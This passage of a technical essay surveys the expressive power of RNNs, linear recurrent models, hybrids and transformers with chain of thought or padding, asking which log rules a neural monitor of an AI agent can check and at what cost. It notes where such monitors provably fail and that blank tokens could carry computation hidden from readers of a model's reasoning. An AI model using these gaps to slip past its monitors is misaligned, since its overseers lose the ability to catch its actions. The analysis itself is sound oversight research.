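Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. Each unit in their networks computes a weighted sum and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The units' values are fractions with as many digits as the computation needs.

A Turing machine's tape is equivalent to two stacks, one holding the symbols to the left of the head and the other those to the right. Moving the head pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof therefore encodes each stack of bits as a single number, a base-4 fraction *q* with the top symbol first. The digit 1 represents a stored 0, and the digit 3 represents a stored 1. An empty stack is the number 0.

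| Operation | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Push the bit *b* | *q*/4 + *b*/2 + 1/4 |
| Read the top bit | σ(4*q* − 2) |
| Pop the top bit *b* | 4*q* − 2*b* − 1 |
| Check that the stack isn't empty | σ(4*q*) |

Pushing a 1 onto an empty stack gives 3/4, and then pushing a 0 gives 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4 × 7/16 − 2 = −1/4 and clips it to 0, which is the symbol just pushed. Popping the 0 gives 3/4 again. The encoding never uses the digits 0 and 2, which leaves a gap between stacks with different top symbols. In ordinary binary, the stacks 0111…1 and 1000…0 would be almost the same number, and σ could not separate them reliably.

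A network with 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine in this way, with about four network steps for each machine step. Each push adds a base-4 digit, or two bits, to the number that stores the stack, so the precision required can grow with every step of the computation. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) that an ordinary 32-bit number has room for only about 15 pushes. Under the scope rule with eight types of permission, each permission takes three pushes, so five open permissions would fill the stack.

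The proof also lets the network keep computing after the input has ended. A monitor has to process the log as it arrives, without that extra time. Weiss and colleagues note that a Turing machine under this restriction can use only as much tape as the input is long, which limits it to context-sensitive languages. A fixed-precision network can still be Turing-complete if it can grow. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* shows that 54 fixed-precision neurons can simulate a universal machine when combined with a memory module that adds neurons as needed.

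According to Šíma (2019), networks of the kind that Siegelmann and Sontag studied are equivalent to finite-state machines, the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, if their weights are integers, and to Turing machines, the highest level, if their weights are fractions. Siegelmann and Sontag add that with arbitrary real numbers as weights, the networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can. The infinitely many digits of a single real number could list the right answer for every possible log, so some network of this kind could even check the code rule.

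### How many states a finite-state network has

A real network has a fixed number of units with fixed precision, so without external storage it is a finite-state machine. But a network whose state consists of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits of state, which allows up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, a number with 19,729 digits.

The network's state can easily hold the 19 bits that the release rule needs for a million events and the 60 bits that the scope rule needs for twenty open permissions. It can even hold an approved command of about 65,000 binary symbols. The pigeonhole argument therefore rules out very little for this network at realistic lengths.

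Besides having enough states, the network must move between them correctly. A transition table for an arbitrary machine of this size would have at least 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits to specify its update, so it can implement only a tiny fraction of the possible tables. In practice, the network is therefore limited by how it can change its state in one step.

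Counting in binary is a simple example. The simplest recurrent network, known as an Elman network, computes

> hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where W and U are matrices of weights, b is a fixed vector, and tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Twenty units that are each near −1 or 1 have enough states to count to a million. But adding one to a binary number flips a digit if all the lower digits are 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. The digit's old value must therefore count against its new value in one case and in favour of it in the other, while the weight that connects them has a fixed sign. Weiss and colleagues proved that an Elman network cannot represent a binary counter. It can still count to any fixed limit by using at least one unit per state, as in the usual simulation of a finite-state machine, but for the release rule that could take half a million units.

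### Counting with gates

Two popular recurrent networks differ in whether they can count. Both use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step to control what it keeps. An LSTM has memory cells that follow the rule

> cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · c̃,

where f is the gate for the old value, i is the gate for new information, and c̃ is a new value between −1 and 1. To monitor the release rule, the network fully opens both gates at each acquisition or release and sets c̃ to +1 or −1. At other events it closes i, and the count stays the same.

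A gated recurrent unit (GRU) uses a single gate z for both purposes:

> hₜ = z · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) · h̃.

A GRU updates each hidden value to a weighted average of the old value and a new one between −1 and 1, so the value never leaves that range. To keep counting, the network would have to use smaller and smaller steps, until it ran out of precision. An LSTM whose input and forget gates are tied so that i = 1 − f can't keep an unbounded count in one cell either.

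*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) proves this difference for idealised networks that take one step per symbol and whose weights grow without limit, so that every gate ends up fully open or fully closed. Under these conditions, Elman networks and GRUs recognise exactly the regular languages. An LSTM with *k* memory cells can reach a number of configurations proportional to *n*ᵏ after *n* symbols, so storing its configuration takes about *k* log *n* bits. This is enough for the release rule but not for the scope rule, which no fixed number of counters can check. Merrill acknowledges that real networks can learn strategies that the idealised case excludes, although adding noise during training seems to make this harder.

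Classical counter machines can only test whether a counter is zero. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) notes that an LSTM can also compare a counter with other thresholds, for example whether it is at most 5. A monitor can use this to raise an alarm when too many permissions are open at once.

Weiss and colleagues describe their LSTMs as having finite precision, but "unbounded" counting assumes that the count never overflows. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) takes finite precision strictly and finds that GRUs and a type of recurrent network that Weiss and colleagues class as able to count are both equivalent to finite-state machines. In the standard 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. In the standard 16-bit format this already happens at 2,048. A release monitor that keeps its count in one 16-bit number would therefore fail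 once 2,048 acquisitions were outstanding, even though the whole state has thousands of times more bits than the rule requires. (In trained LSTMs, small errors in each step can make the count drift much earlier.)

Networks with equal amounts of memory may also differ in what they can compute. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) compares the LSTM with the quasi-recurrent network, whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols and not on its own state. The memory of both grows in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. But only the LSTM can check a counter before subtracting from it, so only the LSTM can maintain a counter that stops at zero instead of going negative. As a result, an LSTM can recognise at least one language that a quasi-recurrent network cannot, however powerful the network that reads the quasi-recurrent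 network's final state. The paper therefore classifies recurrent networks by how fast their memory grows and by what kind of update they use.

### Linear updates and the toggle rule

An LSTM has to finish one step before it can start the next, which makes training on long sequences slow. Many newer recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, use a linear update:

> hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ.

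The matrix Aₜ and the vector bₜ may depend on the current input but not on the state. Repeated substitution turns the state into a sum of terms such as A₅A₄A₃b₂, the contribution of the second event to the state after the fifth. A computer can process a whole training sequence in parallel by multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on.

This can make the network as shallow as a transformer. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) examines two common designs, S4 and Mamba. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so the products are powers of one matrix. Mamba uses diagonal matrices, which multiply each coordinate of the state by its own number, so their products reduce to products of ordinary numbers and the order does not matter. TC0 circuits can compute the powers, the products and the final sums,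 so with precision proportional to log *n* both designs recognise only languages in TC0. Neither can check the swap rule at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. An earlier proof that linear models can simulate any recurrent network allowed an unlimited number of layers.

Mamba can't check the toggle rule either, although that rule is in TC0. The numbers on its diagonals lie between 0 and 1. In a log of only toggles, each toggle changes a coordinate from *h* to *ah* + *b*. Because *a* is not negative, the coordinate's successive values all move in the same direction, so at fixed precision they eventually stop changing, while the right answer keeps alternating. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which it stretches some direction without turning it, or a complex number if the matrix rotates. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues,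 2024) extends the argument to matrices that are not diagonal, proving that at fixed precision, no linear recurrent network whose matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues can compute parity at all lengths, however many layers it has.

One negative number is enough to fix this. If each toggle changes *h* to 1 − *h* and every other event leaves it alone, *h* alternates between 0 and 1. In Mamba, a designer can replace each diagonal entry *s* with 2*s* − 1, so that the entries range from −1 to 1, without extra computation. The mode rule doesn't need negative numbers, because each mode switch can multiply the old value by 0 and write the new mode. Grazzi and colleagues cite a proof that diagonal networks with positive entries can recognise every star-free language.

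Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo 3 requires a matrix, or a product of matrices, that rotates the state. Diagonal matrices of real numbers can't do this, even with negative entries, so a network limited to them can't track a lock that cycles through three positions.

### Tracking swaps with reflections

To track swaps, an update has to move numbers from one coordinate to another. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, uses matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length one, and β is a number. If k has the entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 for two slots and 0 elsewhere, the effect on the contents *x* and *y* of those slots depends on β:

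> β = 1: (*x*, *y*) becomes ((*x* + *y*)/2, (*x* + *y*)/2)
>
> β = 2: (*x*, *y*) becomes (*y*, *x*)

The original DeltaNet restricts β to the range from 0 to 1, so it can average two slots but not swap them. Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range. For the swap rule, the state can be five numbers, with a 1 for the slot that holds the secret. If the secret starts in slot 3, the third number starts as 1.

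| Event | State if β can be 2 | State if β is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Swap 3,5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, ½, 0, ½ |
| Swap 1,5 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, 0, ½, 0, ¼ |

With the wider range, the state shows that the secret is now in slot 1, whereas with the original range and β = 1, the largest number is still in slot 3, where the secret started. One layer can follow the swaps, and another can record whether the agent has ever published slot 1 at the wrong time.

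The swap matrix has an eigenvalue of −1, and small deviations from this value compound with each swap. If a network learns −0.999 instead, 10,000 swaps of the same two slots shrink the difference between their contents to less than 0.005% of its original size.

An event that rearranges *k* slots at once needs a product of up to *k* − 1 such matrices. With long enough products, linear recurrent networks can recognise every regular language, although the number of layers in Grazzi and colleagues' construction may grow exponentially with the number of states in the finite-state machine. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that one layer is enough if each symbol can select any matrix. The network's state vector then has one coordinate for each state of the machine, and each symbol's matrix encodes that symbol's column of the transition table. A nonlinear step inside the recurrence also works,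 but it prevents parallel training.

All this assumes that the monitor's input shows which swaps took place. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers swaps that happen only with some probability. A linear network can track *n* items in *n* − 1 dimensions if every swap is certain. If swaps are uncertain, a full description of the available information needs a probability for each possible arrangement, or 120 numbers for five slots.

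Whether a deployed model can track toggles or swaps may thus depend on the range of one coefficient. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that three large language models with a gated version of DeltaNet (Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5) do not use the extended range. By Grazzi and colleagues' theorem, the recurrent layers in these models could not, on their own, enforce the toggle rule on inputs of every length.

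### The price of training in parallel

Even the best linear update seems weaker than a nonlinear one. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that linear recurrent networks can solve only problems in PNC1. These are the problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits that add and multiply whole numbers, then test whether the result is positive. PNC1 contains NC1 and is probably only slightly larger. DeltaNet and RWKV-7, both linear networks, can solve problems as hard as any in PNC1, such as finding the sign of an entry in a long product of 3-by-3 matrices.

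Nonlinear networks can follow chains of any length. Suppose a log records who hands a key to whom among *n* agents, each agent passes it on at most once, and the senders' numbers always increase. The monitor has to report who holds the key at the end. It can store the current holder's number and replace it with the recipient's whenever the holder appears as a sender, which takes a number of bits proportional to log *n*. A one-layer nonlinear network can do this, but linear networks cannot unless such problems have much shallower circuits than anyone has found.

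The extra power of nonlinear networks makes them harder to train in parallel. For sequences of 64,000 to a million symbols, their best known circuits are 16 to 20 times as deep as those for transformers, while those for linear networks are only about three times as deep. When the number of bits grows as a power of *n*, nonlinear networks can solve problems that probably cannot be parallelised effectively. Designers who want to train on long logs therefore have a reason to accept a linear update, even though a nonlinear one can track more.

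### Combining recurrence and attention

A fixed-size state can store only a limited amount of information, however the network updates it. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) reports a 2024 result that recurrent networks fail to copy sequences with more information than their state can hold. In Merrill, Li and colleagues' model, Olmo Hybrid, the state of one recurrent layer takes up 1.05 MiB. The memory an attention layer needs grows with the context, and at 32,000 tokens (the units in which language models read text) it takes up 128 MiB even in a memory-saving version.

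The form of a network's state can be more restrictive than its size. Each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads that work in parallel. To store a value, a head multiplies it by a key and adds the result to a matrix. It later uses a query to read the value out. The keys have 96 coordinates, and at most 96 such vectors can all be perpendicular to each other, so a head can keep at most 96 arbitrary records completely separate, even though its matrix contains 18,432 numbers.

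Attention, by contrast, can check the copy rule in three layers. Suppose a marker at position *m* separates the approved command from the executed one, and each position receives its own number as input. In the first layer, every position looks up *m*. In the second, each position *i* after the marker looks up the symbol at position *i* − *m*. It does this by giving each position *j* the score 2*j*(*i* − *m*) − *j*², which is highest when *j* = *i* − *m*. The network then compares the two symbols, and the third layer checks whether any pair differed. If an end marker counts as matching the marker at *m*, this also detects commands of the wrong length. The numbers need only O(log *n*) bits.

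Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters, three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and the extended range for β. Merrill, Li and colleagues proved that such a model can do tasks that neither kind of layer can do alone. For example, suppose a monitor reads a log that first labels *n* files as public or secret and assigns a file to each of five slots. The agent then makes a long series of swaps and publishes the file in slot one. A hybrid can use its recurrent layers to track which file ends up there, then use attention to look up its label. It can also look up the five labels first and then swap them. A transformer cannot do the task at every length if TC0 is smaller than NC1, and a recurrent network cannot do it because its state is too small to store all the labels. It is an open question whether alternating between the two kinds of layer more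 than once adds further power.

Hybrids have a more general advantage over transformers if the input ends with enough blank symbols, which give the model room for more parallel computation. Transformers then recognise exactly the languages in TC0, while hybrids can recognise every language in NC1. In the proof, which uses Barrington's theorem, the attention layers translate the problem into a series of swaps among five objects, and a recurrent layer carries out the swaps.

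Other papers study what attention and recurrent layers each contribute to a hybrid model. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer and one attention layer can together solve selective copying, where the symbols to copy are scattered among irrelevant ones, using vectors whose size grows only logarithmically. The task resembles applying the copy rule to a log in which unrelated events interrupt a command. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested trained hybrids by keeping either the attention layers' stored entries or the recurrent state from a text and resetting the other. It concludes that the recurrent state does not serve as a memory for looking up particular items. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) describes some recent designs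 in which recurrent layers read a fixed number of the attention layers' stored entries at each step.

### The eight rules compared

The table shows, for attention alone and for recurrence alone, whether some setting of the weights checks each rule exactly at every length. The attention column covers networks with a fixed number of layers, average hard attention, position numbers in the input and O(log *n*) bits per number. The recurrence column covers networks with a fixed total number of bits and an update rich enough for the rule, such as, for swaps, DeltaNet's update with the extended range.

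| Rule | Fixed-depth attention | Bounded-memory recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes |
| Mode | Yes | Yes |
| Toggle | Not ruled out by the TC0 bound | Yes |
| Swap | No, if TC0 is smaller than NC1 | Yes |
| Release | Yes | Only up to a fixed count |
| Scope | Not ruled out by the TC0 bound | Only up to a fixed depth |
| Copy | Yes | Only up to a fixed length |
| Code | No | No |

With the most expressive updates, bounded memory can check exactly the regular rules at every length, so the recurrence column matches the Chomsky hierarchy. This doesn't hold for weaker updates, and Mamba's original update fails even on the toggle rule. The limits on count, depth and length may also be far higher than any log the monitor reads will reach.

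A recurrent network can check the swap rule with a memory of five numbers, but checking the copy rule requires memory that grows with the length of the command. Attention can check the copy rule in three layers, but no fixed number of layers is enough for the swap rule if TC0 is smaller than NC1. On that assumption, bounded-memory recurrence and fixed-depth attention can each check a rule that the other can't, so no single ranking, whether based on the Chomsky hierarchy or on circuit classes, can place one above the other.

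## What working steps and external memory add

The limits on fixed-depth transformers apply to a single forward pass, in which the network reads the log once and answers immediately. Current language models usually write intermediate tokens and read them back before answering, which is called chain of thought. The number of tokens a developer allows changes which rules the network can check, even if its weights stay the same. This is another reason Premise 3 fails, since it assigns each architecture to one level of the Chomsky hierarchy and a transformer's class depends on how someone runs it.

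### How a written token adds depth

In one forward pass, each layer computes its vectors from those in the layer below, so no sequence of dependent calculations can be longer than the number of layers. Writing a token removes this limit, because the output of the last layer becomes an input to the first. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. A model with 30 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 30,000 layers of calculation in sequence.

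A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, far less than the vectors inside the network, but it can still name any state of a machine with 100,000 states. The swap rule, which forbids the agent to publish slot 1 while that slot holds the secret, needs only six states, one for each of the five slots and one for an alarm. If the secret starts in slot 3, for example, the network can keep track of it by writing down the secret's slot after each event.

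| | Event | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap 3,5 | 5 |
| 2 | Swap 1,2 | 5 |
| 3 | Swap 4,5 | 4 |
| 4 | Publish slot 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Swap 1,4 | 1 |
| 6 | Swap 2,3 | 1 |
| 7 | Swap 1,3 | 3 |
| 8 | Swap 2,3 | 2 |
| 9 | Swap 1,2 | 1 |
| 10 | Publish slot 1 | Alarm |

Each token depends only on the event beside it and the token above it, so the network only has to work out one swap at a time. Without the tokens, it would have to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers, which is easy for eight swaps but impossible for arbitrarily many if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

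Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this method works for every regular language. In their version, the network reads the whole log before it writes anything, so it must use attention to find event *i* again when it writes the state after that event. For a log of *n* events, the network writes *n* + 1 tokens, the last of which is the verdict.

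Li and colleagues tested the idea on transformers trained to combine permutations of five objects. Accuracy without a chain of thought was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five answers, but even networks with few layers did well when they used one. The chain also gives a network more training signal. To check whether this explained the improvement, they trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. Those networks did much worse than the ones with a chain, especially when the networks had few layers.

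### From a few tokens to unlimited tokens

The table shows how the class grows with the number of tokens, for transformers that store each number in a logarithmic number of bits.

| Tokens written for a log of length *n* | What transformers can recognise |
|---|---|
| None, or proportional to log *n* | Only languages in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages and some others, but only context-sensitive ones |
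| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the languages in PTIME |
| Unlimited | Every language that a Turing machine recognises |

A chain of logarithmic length adds very little, because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. Suppose the log has a million events and the chain has 20 tokens, each 0 or 1. There are about a million such chains, and a separate copy of the circuit checks whether the network would have written every token in each one. Exactly one chain passes, and its last token is the answer. The circuit becomes about a million times larger but hardly any deeper, so it stays in TC0. This argument by Li and colleagues improves on a bound of Merrill and Sabharwal, who had shown only that logarithmic memory is enough to simulate such a transformer.

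With a linear number of tokens, a transformer can do everything that a Turing machine can do in linear time. This covers the release, scope and copy rules, which a machine with a work tape can check in linear time, but not the code rule. A Turing machine simulating the transformer needs space only for the written tokens and a little working memory, so a transformer with a linear number of tokens can't go beyond the context-sensitive languages. It also can't recognise every context-free language unless some algorithm recognises all of them in roughly quadratic time. The best known method relies on matrix multiplication and takes somewhat longer.

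With a polynomial number of tokens, a network can also apply rules such as authorisation policies made of if-then statements, for example "if the user is an administrator and the ticket is open, allow access". Working out what a long list of such statements implies is one of the hardest problems in PTIME, so a TC0 circuit could solve it only if TC0 equals PTIME.

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume average hard attention, let each position attend only to strictly earlier ones, and slightly generalise the usual normalisation step. Li and colleagues proved that, with softmax attention and constant precision, *T* tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with *T* gates, because each token can give the output of one gate. But their positional encodings contain the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs a different network.

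### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine changes its tape in place, whereas a transformer can only add tokens to the end of its text. The transformer therefore keeps a list of changes instead of a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which its head moved. Before writing the next token, the network has to work out which symbol the head is now reading. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it does this:

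1. Add up all the moves so far to find the head's current cell.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was at that cell.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote in that step.

If the head has never visited a cell, that cell is blank. The input has its own tape, which the network reads by looking up the event at the head's position. In the following example, the work tape starts empty, with the head at cell 0.

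| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Blank | A | Right |
| 2 | 1 | Blank | B | Right |
| 3 | 2 | Blank | C | Left |
| 4 | 1 | B | D | Left |
| 5 | 0 | A | A | Right |
| 6 | 1 | D | | |

The tokens contain only the machine's state and the last two columns. At step 6, the network adds up three moves to the right and two to the left, which puts the head at cell 1. The head wrote B there at step 2 and D at step 4, so it now reads D. The B is still in the text, but D has replaced it on the tape.

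Attention computes averages instead of sums, so after *i* tokens, cell *x* appears as the fraction *x*/*i*, and the same cell has a different value at every step. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the network's normalisation step, which rescales the vector (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*) to length one. This cancels the factor 1/*i*, so the result depends only on *x*. The dot product of two such vectors equals 1 if the cells are the same and is smaller otherwise, so attention can search for a match. An extra term in the score makes attention select the most recent match.

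*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) credits the fundamental construction to Pérez and colleagues, who used a transformer with a separate encoder and decoder. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues took a shortcut by showing that a transformer can simulate a recurrent network and then relying on Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines.

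### Softmax attention and counters

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that all earlier proofs of this kind used hard attention. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, which makes it difficult to pick out the head's last visit to a cell. Jiang and colleagues avoided this search by simulating counter machines, which are as powerful as Turing machines if they have enough counters and time. Each token the network writes represents one transition, so the network can find a counter's value by counting how often each transition occurs.

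For example, the network can test whether a log contains an even number of toggles by repeatedly writing a token that means "subtract two". After writing each token, it compares the number of toggles with twice the number of tokens written. If the log has six toggles, the third token brings the difference to zero, and the network accepts. If it has five, the third token takes the difference from 1 to −1, and the network rejects. C-RASP, the counting language that matches a kind of softmax transformer, cannot express this test without a chain of thought.

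C-RASP without information about positions stays limited even with an unlimited chain of working steps. Jiang and colleagues proved that a finite-state machine with polynomially many states can match any such program on all inputs of up to *n* symbols. The scope and copy rules need exponentially many states, so these programs cannot implement them, however long the chain.

Adding a relative positional encoding makes softmax transformers Turing-complete, but the method used in the proof requires impractically many tokens. The network first writes filler tokens until the length of its text, in binary, encodes where each type of event occurs in the log. This takes more than 2,000 tokens for a log of ten events and more than two trillion for forty. Jiang and colleagues leave open the minimum number of tokens softmax attention needs.

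### How long the chain has to be

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with unique hard attention need no chain of thought for regular languages in AC0. For all other regular languages, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input. The approval and mode rules are in AC0, but the toggle and swap rules are not. The chain in the swap example, which uses one token per event, is therefore as short as possible for these transformers, up to a constant factor.

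To prove this, Amiri and colleagues extend Hahn's method of fixing some of the events in advance. Each written token then depends on only a limited number of the remaining events, so fixing those too determines the token. If the chain is much shorter than the log, repeating this for every token determines the whole chain, including the answer, while leaving many events free. Changing one of the free events into a toggle would then reverse the correct answer to the toggle rule without changing the network's answer, so the network must be wrong on some log.

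They also trained transformers to compute parity on strings of up to 500 symbols. The networks still succeeded when they output only about every third running result, but not when they output far fewer.

The theorem concerns the worst case and applies only to hard attention. For transformers with average hard or softmax attention and logarithmic precision, the argument about trying all chains gives a much weaker bound. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a chain for the swap rule must grow faster than log *n*. The argument gives no bound for the toggle rule, which is in TC0. It is an open question whether a more realistic transformer could learn a much shorter chain for such rules.

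### Blank tokens

A chain of thought gives the network extra positions to compute in and intermediate results to read. Researchers separate these two effects with padding, which adds blank tokens, such as dots, after the input. The network doesn't have to write the blanks, so it can process them all in one pass. Padding is therefore faster than a chain of thought but adds no serial depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with polynomially many blanks recognise exactly the languages in TC0. The blanks store intermediate results. For instance, to check a condition on every combination of three events, the network assigns one blank to each combination, which takes a million blanks for a log of 100 events. Since the toggle and scope rules are in TC0, some transformer with enough padding can check each of them exactly.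 The TC0 bound on transformers without padding did not settle whether they could do so. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, padded transformers still cannot check the swap rule exactly.

Most details of the transformer make no difference to this result. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that padded transformers recognise the same class of languages with softmax attention as with average hard attention, provided that a simple algorithm can adjust the weights to the input length. Wider vectors don't enlarge the class once each position has enough bits to tell the positions apart. Precision does matter, because with a constant number of bits per number, padded transformers recognise only languages in AC0.

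Blank tokens are also a concern for anyone checking a model's reasoning by reading its chain, because the model could use them for calculations that the text doesn't show. But Amiri and colleagues proved that a model with unique hard attention can't compute parity using blanks alone unless their number grows faster than any polynomial.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it answers. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Huginn, a language model that repeats a block of four layers. Each round passes the full vectors at every position to the next round, and these vectors hold far more information than a single written token.

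A few rounds can therefore compute what would otherwise take a long chain of working steps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a number of rounds logarithmic in the input length is enough for every regular language. The network combines events into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, like the NC1 circuit for the swap rule. It needs weights for only 17 layers, eight that it repeats and nine that it runs once at the end.

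An ordinary transformer can do the same with 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 separate layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 events, 80 for 262,144 and 85 for a million. The formula adds four layers each time the sequence doubles in length. Trained transformers came close to this, needing about 4.8 more layers per doubling to track permutations of five objects. In six-layer networks, doubling the width extended the length they could track by only about seven symbols.

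If a looped network also has padding, a number of rounds proportional to (log *n*)ᵈ lets it solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, those solvable by polynomial-size circuits with majority gates whose depth grows at that rate. Such a network can check whether a credential traces back to an approved user through any number of delegations. It first records which users have a direct link, then joins pairs of paths in each round to find paths of at most two links, then four, then eight. For 1,000 users, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction takes 38 layers but a billion blank tokens. Another of Amiri and colleagues' bounds shows that a hard-attention network using a chain of thought instead needs a number of tokens at least proportional to the length of the list of delegations. Padded looped networks probably still cannot evaluate the if-then authorisation policies, because problems as hard as any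 in PTIME do not seem to have fast parallel solutions.

Le and colleagues caution against attributing such results to loops alone. In one proof they discuss, *m* loops reproduce the result of *m* chain steps, but the network also gets *m* extra positions, wider vectors and more attention heads. Loops also don't improve everything in practice. In one comparison they report, a model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for a model with 24 separate layers, but it was worse at predicting text.

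### Neural stacks and tapes

A chain of thought only grows, but a network can also have an external memory that it can overwrite. In a stack network, a recurrent network reads each event and the top symbol of a stack, then pushes a symbol, pops one or leaves the stack unchanged. If the recurrent part has finitely many states, the whole system is a deterministic pushdown machine, so it can check the scope rule at any depth of nesting.

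Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, but a switch from push to pop is all or nothing. The usual design therefore gives each of the three actions a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and replaces the stack with the weighted average of the three results. If the correct action always has weight 1, this is an ordinary stack. If it has weight 0.99 at every step, only about 13% of the average comes from the correct sequence of actions after 200 events.

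With a single stack, these networks still can't check every context-free rule, because they are deterministic. The logs that violate the copy rule form a context-free language, but no deterministic pushdown machine can recognise them. If one could, swapping its accept and reject answers would give a pushdown machine that recognises the logs that obey the rule, and no pushdown machine can do that.

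The system can simulate any Turing machine if it has two stacks, or a tape whose head moves in both directions, and may keep running between events. A network with a tape can check the copy rule by writing down the approved command, moving back to the start and comparing it with the executed one. Moving back takes as many steps as the command has symbols. If the network gets only one step per event, it again can't go beyond the context-sensitive languages. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 paper in which Dale Schuurmans argues that language models with external memory are computationally universal.

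### The delay for a monitor

A monitor that writes out its working steps can in principle check rules that a single pass cannot, but it takes longer to answer. If it starts writing only when the log is complete, checking the swap rule takes about one token per event. At 100 tokens a second, checking a log of a million events would take nearly three hours.

The monitor can avoid most of this wait by writing the secret's slot after each event, while the agent is still working, so that it is never more than one token behind. But in a transformer, each new token attends to all earlier entries, so the time per token still grows with the log. For the swap rule, a developer could discard the old entries, because only the last written slot and the new event matter.

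Spreading the work across events helps less with harder rules. If the agent has to wait for a verdict before each action, and the monitor may write at most *k* tokens per event, the monitor writes at most *kn* tokens over *n* events. It can therefore check only context-sensitive rules that some algorithm can decide in roughly quadratic time. A rule that takes *n*² tokens requires an average of *n* tokens per event, so in a log of a million events, the agent would wait nearly three hours on average for each verdict.

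No token limit is high enough for a monitor to check the code rule in every case, because the rule forbids submitting any program that would ever open a network connection. Even with an unlimited chain of thought, a monitor that simulates a submitted program never reaches a verdict if the program runs forever without opening a connection.

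## Whether the limits matter at real input lengths and error rates

Premise 4 is that no setting of the weights computes a rule above the network's rung. Even with circuit classes in place of rungs, this only rules out computing the rule exactly at every input length, which a developer may not need. Every deployed monitor has a maximum input length, so it can read only a finite set of logs. And the logs it gets wrong may almost never come up in deployment.

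### A table of every log

DeepSeek (2026) reports a maximum input of one million tokens for its V4 language models. Only finitely many logs fit within that limit, so any set of them is finite and therefore a regular language. Circuit classes also don't distinguish between rules at a fixed length, because a constant-depth circuit can implement any rule by looking up each log in a table. Premise 4 therefore rules out nothing when inputs have a maximum length.

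This is true even of the code rule, which forbids submitting any program that would ever open a network connection. Some finite table correctly lists which programs of up to a million tokens would do so. But no algorithm can produce the right table for every maximum length, because it could then be used to determine whether any given program breaks the rule, which is undecidable.

For the other rules, a lookup table quickly becomes too large. The swap rule forbids publishing slot one while it holds the secret. There are ten possible swaps among the five slots, so there are 10ⁿ possible logs of *n* swaps. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. If each parameter stored the answer for one log, the model could cover logs of up to 12 swaps. A table for 100 swaps would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

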